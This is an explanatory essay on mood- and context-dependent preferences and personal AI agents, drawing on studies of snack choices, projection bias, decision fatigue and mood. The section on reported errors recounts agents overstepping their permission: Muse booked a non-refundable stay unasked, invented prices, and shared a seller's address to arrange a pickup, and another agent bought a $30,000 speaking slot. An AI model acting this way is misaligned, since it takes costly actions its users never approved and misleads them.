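# Mood- and context-dependent preferences and AI assistants that act on a user's behalf

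## Acting for someone whose wishes change with their state

A personal agent is an AI assistant that carries out tasks such as buying, booking and messaging for a user. It infers what the user wants from instructions, past orders and past conversations. But what people want changes with their mood, tiredness and hunger, the time of day, and who they are with, and most of an agent's information about a user comes from other occasions.

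A user might come home exhausted and ask an agent to "get me some dinner" without mentioning that tonight they would much rather have soup than their usual spicy food. Their order history is full of spicy dishes and they have said more than once that they love them, so an agent that relies on this information would order something like noodles in chilli oil.

### State, context and disposition

The exhaustion is a state, which is a passing condition such as mood, hunger or fatigue that lasts minutes to days. Context means the circumstances outside the person, such as time, place, company and purpose (here, a weekday evening at home, alone). A disposition is a lasting pattern in what a person wants, including how their wishes vary with their state. "Likes spicy food" is therefore only part of this user's disposition, and a fuller statement would be "likes spicy food, except when worn out".

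A ranking of options that changes with the person's state is a state-dependent preference. Write u(x, s) for the value that the person places on option x in state s. Some invented numbers for two dinners and two states:

| | Rested | Exhausted |
|---|---|---|
| Spicy noodles | 8 | 3 |
| Plain soup | 5 | 6 |

Each column shows the user's ranking in one state. The user prefers noodles when rested and soup when exhausted. Suppose the user is rested on nine evenings out of ten. The average value of noodles is then 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5, and the average value of soup is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 6 = 5.1. An agent that has learned only these averages will order noodles every evening, including the one when the user is exhausted and would prefer soup, even though it is right about what the user prefers on average.

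Ranking dinners on a given evening requires only the order of the numbers within a column. Averaging across evenings also requires that a point of value when the user is rested be worth the same as a point when they are exhausted, and no choice between dinners within a single state can confirm that. The notation also holds context fixed, though the same user might have a different set of numbers with a guest at the table.

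This user's choice changes from noodles on Monday to soup on Tuesday, but the four numbers in the table stay the same. A person can be stable in the sense that u stays the same for years, even while their choices change daily because s changes. So whether a preference counts as "stable" or "transient" depends partly on whether one is describing the choice or the rule behind it.

If anything can count as part of s, then u never changes by definition, and even giving up meat for good is only a change in s. Restricting s to conditions that pass within minutes or days avoids this, because giving up meat then counts as a change in u. An agent that has only the order history may still be unable to tell a change in s from a change in u. Five evenings of soup fit a hard week at work about as well as a lasting change of taste, which is one reason the design of an agent's memory matters.

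### Why an agent cannot ask about everything

Asking the user in advance what they want in every situation would take too long, because each yes-or-no feature that affects a decision doubles the number of possible situations. Suppose ten features affect what the user wants for dinner: whether they are tired, hungry, in low spirits, unwell, alone, at home, in a hurry, short of money, due to get up early, or bored with what they ate yesterday. These give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. At five seconds an answer, the questions about dinner would take about 85 minutes, and the user would still have to answer others about travel, gifts and replies to email.

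That figure is an upper limit. If each feature changed the value of a dish by the same amount regardless of the others, eleven ratings of the dish would be enough: one for a baseline evening and one for each feature. If every pair of features could also interact, 45 more would be needed, for a total of 56. Features do interact, as when the exhausted user may want the noodles after all if friends have come round, but it is hard to know beforehand which interactions matter for a particular person.

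In practice people write a few coarse rules instead. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* recommends, for example, telling the agent that a budget is a spending limit, not permission to buy, and that approval of one message does not extend to later ones. Such rules are useful because they ignore nearly all of the 1,024 combinations. They protect the user's money and privacy on any evening, but they don't help the agent choose between noodles and soup.

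An agent could also ask the user that night what they want for dinner, which takes one question instead of a thousand. But it would have to ask every night, and the user would delegate little if they still had to choose dinner each time.

### What personal agents did in late 2026

Three large AI companies released personal agents within seven weeks in the autumn of 2026. Meta announced Muse on 8 September, initially for users in the United States. OpenAI followed later that month with Dots, agents that help with meetings, travel arrangements and budgets, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Anthropic opened a preview of Claude Duet on 21 October, according to its *Release notes* (2026).

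OpenAI's Dots are well suited to the dinner errand. They can book restaurant tables, order groceries and draw on a user's past ChatGPT conversations to remember preferences, iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers* reports. Duet is more of an office assistant. Anthropic acknowledged at its launch that the agent can misjudge urgency and is less effective at personal tasks such as booking tickets, according to CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*. Muse struggled with all three basic errands, including dinner, in the launch-week test behind PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Can’t Order a Pizza Without Help*. PYMNTS blamed the logins, app connections and checkout rather than the model's reasoning.

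Many people have tried these agents, but far fewer let them buy things. Muse passed 10 million downloads in little over two months, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than a quarter of its weekly users shop with it. Yet Reuters' *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026) cites an estimate from the software company Salesforce that only 8% of US shoppers use agents for purchases. It also cites a separate report by the payments company Global Payments that gives 39% for China. According to a second-hand account on the Hungarian news site Infostart, a survey by the US National Retail Federation found that 6% of people who use AI for shopping let it make the purchase, and that 45% said nothing would persuade them to. The two US figures are hard to reconcile, since the federation's is lower despite counting only people who already use AI,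 so they support only a rough estimate of under a tenth.

All three companies have their agents seek approval for some actions and not for others:

- **Muse.** A separate system called Sentinel decides whether each action that Muse proposes goes ahead, stops or waits for the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Sensitive actions need approval, while lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised proceed without it.
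- **Dots.** These start with built-in rules for when to act and when to ask, and users can add their own, as Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* explains. For a purchase through OpenAI's payment feature, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026).
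- **Duet.** Anthropic designed it to check with the user before any message, payment, signature or deletion, according to ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026). Payments need fresh approval each time. Trading securities and moving money between bank accounts are off limits even with approval, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) reports.

These rules sort actions by type and by how much harm they could do. As the companies describe them, none depends on the user's state. An approval request does let the user's current state affect the decision, because an exhausted user who sees "spicy noodles, $14" can refuse. But the companies have reason to limit these requests. Anthropic told Help Net Security that "too many requests teach people to tap through them", and Meta's executives made much the same point to Axios.

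Approval also comes late, after the agent has selected what to show. For example, in a trial between 9 and 20 November 2026, Reuters gave Muse a $200 budget and asked it to buy gifts for five family members, for delivery by 23 November. Muse asked about the recipients, made suggestions and sought approval before each purchase. It bought several items, some of which arrived on time, but retailers' bot defences blocked other purchases. After three failed attempts to buy a $25.99 skincare set from the cosmetics chain Ulta, Muse made a purchase from a competitor, Sephora.

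In the most relevant part of the trial, Muse set its own $60 limit for athletic shoes to stay within the overall budget, then suggested only one brand, Skechers. It suggested Nike and Adidas only after the tester told it to raise the limit, although both brands sell plenty of shoes for less than $60. A user can turn down a pair of Skechers, but will find it much harder to object to an assumption that removed the alternatives before the list appeared. The same could happen if an agent offers a tired user five dinner restaurants that all specialise in chilli. Because the five relatives were fictional, the trial could establish whether the parcels arrived but not whether anyone would have liked their contents.

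### The errors that users reported

The most serious reports concern permission. Paul (2026), in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described things Muse had done unasked. A fuller printing of the same investigation, Reuters' *Not a-Muse-d!*, includes one employee's report that the agent booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Other employees reported that it invented prices for products they bought, which cost them money. Meta's spokesperson called the examples "isolated incidents". The Airbnb case rests on one employee's account, so it is not evidence of how common such bookings are. But it illustrates why it matters when an agent asks permission, because asking after a non-refundable booking is of little use.

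Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, describes a Facebook Marketplace sale in which Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out the seller's address and arranged a pickup without the seller realising that someone was coming. According to Infostart, Meta responded that the seller had earlier authorised Muse to send messages on his behalf. Both accounts may be accurate. A person can agree to an agent handling messages without expecting a stranger at the door late in the evening, and the permission did not distinguish between the two.

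Unspoken conditions caused trouble with other agents too. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* retells the case of Sebastian Heyneman, a startup founder who told an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent secured one for $30,000, which he could not afford. Like the tired user, who did not mention being tired, Heyneman had not said that the price had to be one he could afford, perhaps because he thought it too obvious to mention.

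Agents also fail to follow wishes that the user has stated explicitly. According to Infostart, the payments company Visa tested 22 models from 12 laboratories, and they failed nearly 43% of its shopping tests. In 54% of the failures, or roughly 23% of all tests, the model recommended buying a product that did not meet the buyer's needs. Even the best models failed almost a fifth of the tests.

None of these reports describes an agent misjudging a user's mood or fatigue, but this is only weak evidence that such misjudgements are rare. People complain about a wrong charge on their card, while the exhausted user with the noodles would probably eat them without complaining.

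### Three questions

The dinner order raises three questions that better permissions and more reliable checkouts would not answer. The evidence on each comes largely from psychology experiments that predate these products.

1. **Should an assistant follow the passing state or the lasting disposition?** For dinner there is no conflict, because soup is what this user's disposition calls for on an exhausted evening, and the user eats it in the state in which they ordered it. The two come apart when the consequences outlast the state. Someone who tells an agent at midnight, in a fury, to send a resignation letter will read the reply in a different mood.

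2. **When should it infer the state instead of asking?** A terse message at eleven at night after a day of back-to-back meetings suggests fatigue. The guess may be wrong, and the user may not want software to make it at all. A question avoids both problems but takes up the user's attention, at a moment when they may have little to spare.

3. **How well do people predict their own wishes?** Rules written in advance assume that a rested person can tell what they will want when exhausted. If people are poor at this, the 1,024 answers would be unreliable even if someone sat down to give them.

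## Snacks chosen a week ahead while hungry or full

Someone who writes rules for an agent on a restful Sunday is choosing in one state for evenings they will spend in another. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, studied the same problem with snacks. They visited banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and a university in Amsterdam and told employees they were giving away free snacks. Each person made an advance choice, picking a snack that would arrive in a week at a stated time of day. When the researchers came back, they let everyone make an immediate choice, picking again at the moment of receiving the snack.

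The options were two fruits (apples and bananas) and four less healthy snacks (Mars bars, Snickers bars, crisps and coated peanuts). To vary hunger, the researchers had some people make the advance choice just after lunch, when most would be full, and others in the late afternoon, when most would be hungry. The snacks were also delivered at one of these two times, which made four groups. The researchers recruited 60 people for each group and analysed the first 50 they found again at the right time, 200 in total.

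Many participants felt they ought to take the snack they had first named. The researchers told them they could have anything, said they did not know what the participants had chosen, and showed them a list containing only names.

### The choices in advance and on the day

| When choosing | At delivery | Chose unhealthy in advance | Switched from fruit to unhealthy | Switched from unhealthy to fruit | Took unhealthy on the day |
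|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 82% | 5% | 92% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | 82% | 7% | 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 44% | 69% | 0% | 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 62% | 8% | 70% |

The last column follows from the others. Of the 50 people who were full both times, for example, 37 chose fruit in advance and 13 chose something unhealthy. On the day, 23 of the 37 switched to an unhealthy snack and one of the 13 switched to fruit, so 35 people (70%) took an unhealthy snack. Across all four groups, the unhealthy share rose from about 51% in advance to 83% on the day. (The 44% may really be 42%, because Read and van Leeuwen's text and table disagree by one person.)

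What people ordered a week ahead depended both on how hungry they would be at delivery and on how hungry they were when they ordered. Among people who would be hungry at delivery, 78% of those who were hungry when they ordered chose an unhealthy snack, compared with 56% of those who had just eaten. Among people who would be full at delivery, the figures were 44% and 26%. The effect of hunger at the time of ordering was larger than would be likely by chance (p < 0.004). It has no good justification, since eating lunch today does not change how hungry anyone will be next week.

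People did adjust for their future hunger, but not enough. Those who expected to be hungry at delivery ordered more unhealthy snacks than those who expected to be full, by 30 points or more.

The second effect is that people chose unhealthy snacks more often to eat immediately than to eat a week later. The share choosing them rose in every group when the choice was immediate, by between 14 and 44 percentage points. Of the 99 people who had first chosen fruit, 70 switched to an unhealthy snack, while 5 of the 101 who had first chosen an unhealthy snack switched to fruit.

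Nobody measured hunger directly, and people are also more tired at half past four than after lunch, so fatigue may explain some of the apparent effect of hunger. *Hunger induced changes in food choice* (2010) describes an experiment in which hungry people gave less weight than full people to whether they liked a snack and more to whether they could have it at once. Hunger can therefore change food choices by itself, though not necessarily by making people want chocolate.

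### Why only one effect is a failure of prediction

Read and van Leeuwen argue that the rise from 51% to 83% isn't entirely due to people not knowing what they will want. People who were hungry both when they ordered and on the day could tell from their present appetite what they would want later. Yet they took more unhealthy snacks than they had ordered, and so did people who were full both times. The researchers compare them to smokers who promise to quit after a last cigarette. These smokers feel exactly how strong the craving is, but they demand a self-control from their future selves that they won't exercise now.

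A standard model in economics shows how someone can foresee everything and still reverse their choice. The present value of an option is

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

where u₀ is the benefit now, u₁ and u₂ are benefits in later periods, δ is an ordinary discount for each period of delay, and β is an extra discount on everything that is not immediate. Read and van Leeuwen give an example with β = 0.5 and no other discounting (δ = 1). A virtuous option yields 25 in the first period and 200 in the second, while a tempting one yields 100 in each.

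- **Choosing for now.** The virtuous option is worth 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 and the tempting one 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150, so the person takes the tempting one.
- **Choosing one period ahead.** Both options now lie entirely in the future, so β halves everything. The virtuous option is worth 0.5 × 225 = 112.5 and the tempting one 0.5 × 200 = 100, so the person orders the virtuous one.

The person knows all four benefits from the start, so the reversal involves no mistaken forecast. But someone who orders crisps for next week because they are hungry today has misjudged what they will want then. The researchers therefore count only the first effect, that of current hunger, as a misprediction.

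This argument leaves open the possibility that a person who is hungry today may be able to predict how much they will want a Snickers next week, but not how hard it will be to refuse one they can eat immediately. Read and van Leeuwen recorded choices but did not ask for predictions, so some of the people who chose fruit may have sincerely expected to stick to it. The results from the two same-state groups do show that a change in hunger cannot explain the whole shift.

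### Projection bias

Projection bias is the tendency to predict future wishes as if they would resemble present ones more than they will. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, gave it a simple formula:

predicted u = (1 − α) · u(x, future state) + α · u(x, present state)

Here u(x, s) is the value of option x in state s, as in the table of dinners, and α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the person predicts their future tastes correctly, and at α = 1 they assume their tastes will not change. In between, they see which way their tastes will change but underestimate how much.

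We can roughly estimate α from the snack data if we assume, as Loewenstein and colleagues do, that the two groups whose state was the same both times reveal people's true preferences. On that assumption, 78% of people want an unhealthy snack when hungry and 26% when full, a difference of 52 points. Of the full people ordering for a hungry afternoon, 78% should have chosen an unhealthy snack but only 56% did, so α = (78 − 56)/52 ≈ 0.42. Of the hungry people ordering for a full afternoon, 26% should have chosen one but 44% did, so α = (44 − 26)/52 ≈ 0.35. The average is about 0.38.

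This is only an illustration. The formula describes how much one person values an option, whereas the percentages are the share of people who chose it, and the two do not necessarily change together. With 50 people in a group, sampling error alone would allow values from about 0.2 to 0.6.

Even so, the estimate helps show when projection bias would spoil a rule written for an agent. The user in the dinner example values noodles at 8 when rested and 3 when exhausted, and soup at 5 when rested and 6 when exhausted. If they have an α of 0.38 and predict, while rested, how much they will value each meal when exhausted, they will put noodles at 0.62 × 3 + 0.38 × 8 = 4.9 and soup at 0.62 × 6 + 0.38 × 5 = 5.6. They will still write the right rule, "soup when I'm exhausted", but they will think it matters much less than it does, because they predict a gap of 0.7 points when the true gap is 3. With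 these numbers, they will write the wrong rule only if α is above 0.5. So projection bias mostly makes rules wrong when the options are close in value, and it makes people less likely to write the other rules at all.

The formula cannot explain why people chose unhealthy snacks more often on the day than in advance. If the immediate choices revealed true preferences, the share of unhealthy snacks chosen in advance should have been between the rates for full and hungry people on the day, which were 70% and 92%. Three of the four groups were below that range, the lowest at 26%.

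Loewenstein and colleagues found similar patterns well beyond food. In one experiment they review, owners of a coffee mug wanted an average of $6.37 to sell it, while people without one would pay only $1.85. The experimenters then rewarded both groups for accurately guessing the other's price. Owners guessed $3.93 and non-owners $4.39, so each group's guess moved only a little over half of the way from its own price to the other's. People also make this error when predicting their own behaviour. In another experiment, people who imagined owning a mug named a lower selling price than they did once they had it.

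### A smaller gap in a later Dutch study

Weijzen (2008), in *Dynamics of Food Choice and Sensory Specific Satiety*, reports a larger study of the gap between advance and immediate choices. Just after lunch, 585 Dutch office workers chose on paper between an apple, a banana, a molasses waffle and a Snickers bar. A week later they chose again from trays of the same snacks. Of the 285 who had picked fruit, 78 (27%) switched to an unhealthy snack, compared with 71% in Read and van Leeuwen's Amsterdam study. Of the 300 who had picked an unhealthy snack, 24 (8%) switched to fruit. Overall, the unhealthy share rose from 51% to 61%, about a third of the increase in the Amsterdam study.

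In a second study, 537 office workers chose from eight snacks on paper and from eight different ones the next day. This time, 24% of those who had chosen a healthy snack on paper switched to an unhealthy one.

Several differences might explain the smaller gap. Four of the six snacks in Amsterdam were unhealthy, compared with two of the four in the later week-long study, so the earlier participants had more temptations. Weijzen suggests that some people felt obliged to keep to their first choice, although the Amsterdam participants felt this too. Women made up 58% of the participants in Amsterdam and 35% in the later study, and the Amsterdam women took more unhealthy snacks on the day than the men did. But in Weijzen's next-day study, women were more likely than men to keep to a healthy choice, so this explanation looks doubtful.

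The later figure is probably the better estimate of the gap, because it comes from nearly three times as many people and a balanced menu. Neither study provides much evidence about ordinary shopping, since a free snack at work may feel like a treat.

Weijzen's studies did not retest whether hunger at the time of ordering affects what people order for later. In the week-long study, everyone made the advance choice after lunch, so there was no hungry group to compare. Hunger at delivery made no detectable difference, but Weijzen also inferred hunger from the time of day, and the "hungry" participants chose between two and four in the afternoon, when many may not have been hungry yet. The evidence that hunger distorts advance snack orders therefore still comes mainly from the original 200 people.

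### Coats and cars

Purchases that depend on the weather provide a test with real money. A winter coat is worth roughly the same to its owner whether they ordered it on a mild day or a freezing one. But if people project today's cold onto the rest of the winter, then on freezing days they will order coats that they later regret.

Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, looked for this regret in returns of cold-weather items. When the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F (about 17°C) lower, the probability of a return was 3.95% higher in relative terms, so a return rate of 10% would rise to about 10.4%. The effect is small, but returns capture only the mistakes that bother buyers enough to send the item back. A fuller model of the same orders gave an α of about 0.5, somewhat above the rough figure from the snacks.

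Cold days might also attract casual buyers, who return more of whatever they order. Or buyers may accurately predict how much they would like a coat in a hard winter, but mistakenly expect the winter to be hard.

Busse, Pope and colleagues (2015) studied a much larger purchase, cars, in *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*. Using data on more than 40 million vehicle transactions, they found that the weather at the time of purchase influenced whether people bought convertibles or four-wheel drives. They consider projection bias, the pull of immediate pleasure and salience as possible causes. Salience here means that sunshine draws a buyer's attention to the folding roof. Buchheim and Kolaska, who studied advance tickets for an outdoor cinema, also distinguish projection bias from salience and from an expectation that present conditions will last.

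An agent would need to respond differently depending on the cause. If a buyer expects too much sunshine, the agent can show them the usual weather for November. That will not help a buyer who knows the climate but overestimates how much they will enjoy driving with the roof open in it.

These errors can also lead people to buy too many durable goods. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that a person with only one chance to buy is as likely to pass up a good purchase as to make a bad one. But most people can buy on any day, and returning something is harder than ordering it, so one day of unusual enthusiasm is enough for a bad purchase, while a day of unusual indifference only postpones a good one. An agent that can buy within seconds of a passing wish makes these bad purchases more likely.

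### A standing order for fruit

Suppose the 99 people in Amsterdam who chose fruit had given an agent a standing order, and it had delivered the fruit without offering a second choice. The agent would have been wrong for 70 of them, judged by what they took when they could choose again. In Weijzen's week-long study, it would have been wrong for 78 of 285. In both studies, a standing order for unhealthy snacks would have matched the choice on the day more than 90% of the time.

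But the snack people took on the day may not be the right standard. If Read and van Leeuwen are right, many of those 70 people had not misjudged themselves. They wanted to eat fruit next week, and they also wanted a Snickers when next week came. An agent that predicted the switch and brought the Snickers would be right about what they wanted at that moment but would disregard their instruction. The experiment doesn't show which choice the participants would have stood by, because nobody asked them again that evening. Some people would want the agent to follow the original order even if they later objected, but they would need to tell it so explicitly.

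Ordering in advance might also have changed what people wanted later. Among people who were full at delivery, 82% of those who had ordered while hungry took an unhealthy snack, compared with 70% of those who had ordered while full. Read and van Leeuwen suggest that planning to eat fruit makes people somewhat more likely to eat it. They noticed the difference only after seeing the data, and with groups of 50 it could easily be due to chance.

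Hunger at the time of ordering is a clearer source of error in these orders. Among people ordering for an afternoon when they would be hungry, 44% of those who had just eaten lunch chose fruit, compared with 22% of those who were hungry when they ordered. If the groups were otherwise alike, about half of the fruit orders in the first group were due to having just eaten. By the same reasoning, about four in ten of the unhealthy snacks that hungry people ordered for after lunch were due to their hunger when ordering.

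An agent could avoid much of this, without asking more questions, by asking at the time of day when the order will apply. It would ask about afternoon snacks at half past four, and it would wait until an evening when the user is exhausted to ask about dinners for such evenings. The other gap would remain, since even people who were hungry both times took more unhealthy snacks on the day than they had ordered.

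## Tired judges, sunny days and the size of fatigue and mood effects

An agent could use the time of day to guess the user's state instead of asking. At nine in the evening, after a full day of meetings, the user is probably tired, and if tired people choose differently, the agent could change the order by itself. This works only if the time is a good guide to the user's state and that state changes choices enough to matter. The most famous evidence that fatigue changes choices that much comes from parole hearings in Israel.

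### Parole rulings before and after a meal

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days. The judges stopped twice a day to eat, which split each day into three sessions. The share of rulings in prisoners' favour was about 65% at the start of each session, fell to nearly zero by the end, and returned to about 65% after the break. All eight judges ruled for prisoners more often at the start of a session than at the end.

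The proposed cause is usually called decision fatigue, the idea that making many decisions wears people down until they choose whichever option takes the least effort. For a parole judge, that option would be refusal, which leaves the prisoner where they are. Favourable rulings did take longer than unfavourable ones (7.4 minutes on average, against 5.2) and needed longer written verdicts (90 words, against 47). But nobody measured how tired or hungry the judges were, and a meal break provides food, rest and perhaps a better mood all at once.

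The result means little unless the prisoners at the start of a session resembled those at the end. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, interviewed lawyers, a parole judge and prison and court staff, and concluded that the order of cases was not random. The boards tried to finish the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Prisoners with a lawyer succeeded 35% of the time, and those without one 15%. This could explain only part of the decline. Even if everyone at the start had a lawyer and nobody at the end did, the success rate would fall from 35% to 15%, much less than Danziger and colleagues found.

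Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, thought the decline was too large to be caused by fatigue. A fall from 65% to 5% is a difference of 1.96 standard deviations, more than twice the conventional threshold for a large effect. Twenty-three laboratories that jointly repeated a standard experiment on mental depletion with 2,142 people found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations.

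Glöckner showed by simulation that a judge who never tires could produce a similar pattern by avoiding cases that look too long to finish before lunch. Favourable rulings take longer, so they tend to move to the next session. With five minutes left, 12% of the favourable cases in the simulation would still fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. If 36% of all cases are favourable, favourable cases will make up only about 13% of those that fit. This explanation requires judges to guess how long the next case will take, and Danziger and colleagues maintain that the judges knew nothing about the next case in advance. Without that foresight, the simulated decline shrank to about 15 points, and it appeared only when Glöckner dropped the last 5% of cases, as the original study had.

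Two of the original researchers later studied the same parole system with new data. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) analysed 804 rulings from 82 days and found that the parole rate fell from about 60% to about 30%. After controlling for the judge, the session and the details of the case, each later place in the order lowered the chance of parole by 1.38 percentage points, so a prisoner heard fifth was about 5.5 points less likely to get parole than one heard first. Later prisoners were less likely to have a lawyer, but the decline remained after controlling for this, and 11 of the 12 characteristics that the researchers checked did not vary with the order. They also found little sign that judges were aiming for a particular session length.

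The order of cases probably has some effect in this parole system, but a much smaller one than the famous result. It may not extend to other courts. Meier and colleagues mention a study of asylum judges who were less likely to grant asylum to the applicants they heard earlier. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (Choudhury and Saravanan, 2026) includes 23 studies, two of them on courts. The larger of those two covered 39,157 cases and found small and inconsistent effects on pretrial release.

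Advocates of automation still often use the original figures. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) documents how often writers on AI in law cite the hungry judges study to suggest that software is unlikely to do worse, and argues that the evidence is too weak to support this. The same caution applies to an assistant that overrides its user on the grounds that tired people choose badly.

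### Nurses at the end of a shift

In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) avoided most of the problems with the parole data. They studied nurses on 1177, a Swedish telephone advice line, who rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone in person. A journal accepted the analysis plan before the researchers had access to the data, so they could not choose a favourable comparison afterwards. The full sample was 231,076 calls and 174 nurses, but the main tests used only the few thousand calls that allowed a fair comparison.

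One comparison used the early afternoon, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap. Morning nurses had worked for an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while afternoon nurses had worked for 0.6 hours and taken about four. Both groups received calls from the same queue in an essentially random order. The other comparison, made in periods of intense work, was between calls just before and just after a break.

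The researchers predicted that tired nurses would more often give a call their own usual rating for that type of call. They also predicted that tired nurses would rate calls as more urgent, which is the safe choice when a nurse would rather not investigate further.

| Comparison | Outcome | Effect of fatigue (95% interval) | Reported evidence for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of one shift and start of another | Nurse's usual rating | Odds × 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 67 to 1 |
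| End of one shift and start of another | Urgency | +0.05 standard deviations (0.00 to 0.10) | 22 to 1 |
| Before and after a break | Nurse's usual rating | Odds × 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | 26 to 1 |
| Before and after a break | Urgency | −0.04 standard deviations (−0.10 to 0.02) | 48 to 1 |

The last column contains Bayes factors, which express how many times more probable the data are if fatigue has no effect than if it has the predicted one. They make the case against a fatigue effect look stronger than it is. A Bayes factor depends on the effect sizes assumed under the rival hypothesis, which here included effects of around 10 points on an urgency scale that runs from 0 to 4. When the assumed effects are that large, almost any small result will favour no effect.

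The researchers designed the study to detect an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations. If the rival hypothesis is that effects are about that size, a rough recalculation changes the 22 to 1 to about 1.4 to 1 in favour of fatigue, which is hardly evidence either way. The other three tests still favour no effect, by about 2, 11 and 15 to 1.

The intervals are a better guide, and they are still consistent with only a small fatigue effect. Six extra hours of work raised the average rating by at most about 0.10 standard deviations, or 0.15 of a point on the five-level scale. However, software guided the nurses through each call, which may have kept their ratings steady. An earlier study of 150 helpline nurses, included in Choudhury and Saravanan's review, found that they became more cautious the longer it had been since their last break.

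Andersson and colleagues also show what they would have found if they had used time of day to measure fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at six in the evening and 21.1% at midnight. The researchers think this rise reflects who is calling rather than decision fatigue, since the types of problem change over the day and ordinary clinics close. An agent that tracked a user's orders by the hour could also mistake other changes for fatigue. Late orders might differ because the nearby restaurants have closed or because the user has company.

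### Doctors' prescriptions over the day

Studies of doctors mostly rely on the clock or the order of appointments, and their results are mixed. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions*, analysed 262,456 appointments with 2,909 Australian family doctors. They predicted that over the day doctors would prescribe more of the drugs that patients often ask for, and fewer preventive drugs that take some explaining. Over 15 further appointments, which is about a normal day's work, the odds of prescribing changed as follows:

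- **Antibiotics** rose by 8.7%, as predicted.
- **Statins** (for cholesterol) fell by 21% and **osteoporosis drugs** by 25%, also as predicted.
- **Opioids** showed no significant change, although the researchers had predicted a rise.
- **Benzodiazepines** (sedatives) fell by 6.3%, the opposite of the prediction, but this result did not recur in a second set of data from 2000 to 2003.

These are changes in odds, so the differences in actual prescriptions are smaller than they sound. An 8.7% rise in the odds would raise the antibiotic prescribing rate from 12.1% overall to about 13.0%, and the statin rate would fall from about 3.6% to 2.9%. The researchers adjusted for the patient's age and several other characteristics, but patients choose their appointments, and someone who wakes up with an infection may get one of the last slots.

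*Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined two million appointments in the Israeli army. Doctors granted sick leave in 12.4% of appointments at eight in the morning and 8.0% at four in the afternoon. They showed no consistent trend in prescribing antibiotics for colds and similar infections, or in ordering spinal X-rays for back pain, though the researchers had chosen both decisions because earlier work suggested that fatigue affected them.

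The two studies also differ on which option is easier for a tired doctor. Maier and colleagues assume that a tired doctor gives patients the antibiotics they want, because refusing takes an explanation. Gutman and colleagues attribute the fall in sick leave to fatigue too, but there the tired doctor refuses what the soldier wants. Another possible explanation for the fall is that seriously ill soldiers come in earlier. If decision fatigue can explain both giving in and refusing, an agent cannot use it to predict what a tired user will choose.

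A third study, *Decision fatigue in hospital medicine* (Kruer, Boyd and colleagues, 2025), examined fatigue that might build up over several days. It followed 43 hospital doctors over 1,306 working days and looked for events that might reflect poor decisions, such as prescribing two drugs that counteract each other. The number of days a doctor had worked in a row made no detectable difference, but each additional patient that day raised the odds of an event by 10.7%.

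Most of that increase probably comes from the number of patients rather than fatigue. The researchers recorded whether at least one event happened on each day, and each extra patient adds another chance of one. Events occurred on about 23% of days, and the typical doctor had 13 patients. If every patient carried the same fixed risk, a fourteenth would raise the odds of an event by about 9% without any effect of fatigue.

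### Asking about life satisfaction on a rainy day

The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported a famous study of mood in *Mood, Misattribution, and Judgments of Well-Being* (1983). Interviewers telephoned students at the University of Illinois, some on sunny days and others on rainy ones, and asked how satisfied they were with their lives as a whole. The interviewers pretended to be calling from another city so they would have a reason to ask some of the students about the weather first.

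Students who had not discussed the weather said they were less satisfied with their lives on rainy days than on sunny ones. When the interviewer had mentioned the weather, students were about equally satisfied on rainy and sunny days. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people use their current mood as information when asked a hard question about their whole life, but discount a gloomy mood once they notice that the rain may be causing it. If this is right, an assistant could remove the influence of a passing mood just by mentioning its likely cause.

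The study had fewer than a hundred participants in six conditions, or about 15 in each. With groups this small, only a very large difference can be statistically significant, so the significant differences tend to be larger than the true effects.

Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless tested the weather effect on a much larger scale in *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?* (2013). They matched survey answers from more than a million Americans, collected over five years, to the weather on the day of each interview. Most weather conditions had no relationship with life satisfaction, and the few effects they found were too small to detect without a sample this large.

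Weather hardly changes how people rate their lives, but mood still might, because the weather may not have changed people's moods much either. *The Effect of Mood on Judgments of Subjective Well-Being* (Yap and colleagues, 2017) addresses this with nine experiments that repeated or adapted the original work with larger samples. They found little consistent evidence that a passing mood changes how satisfied people say they are with their lives. Since there is no reliable effect of mood to remove, there is little reason to expect an assistant to help much by reminding its user about the rain.

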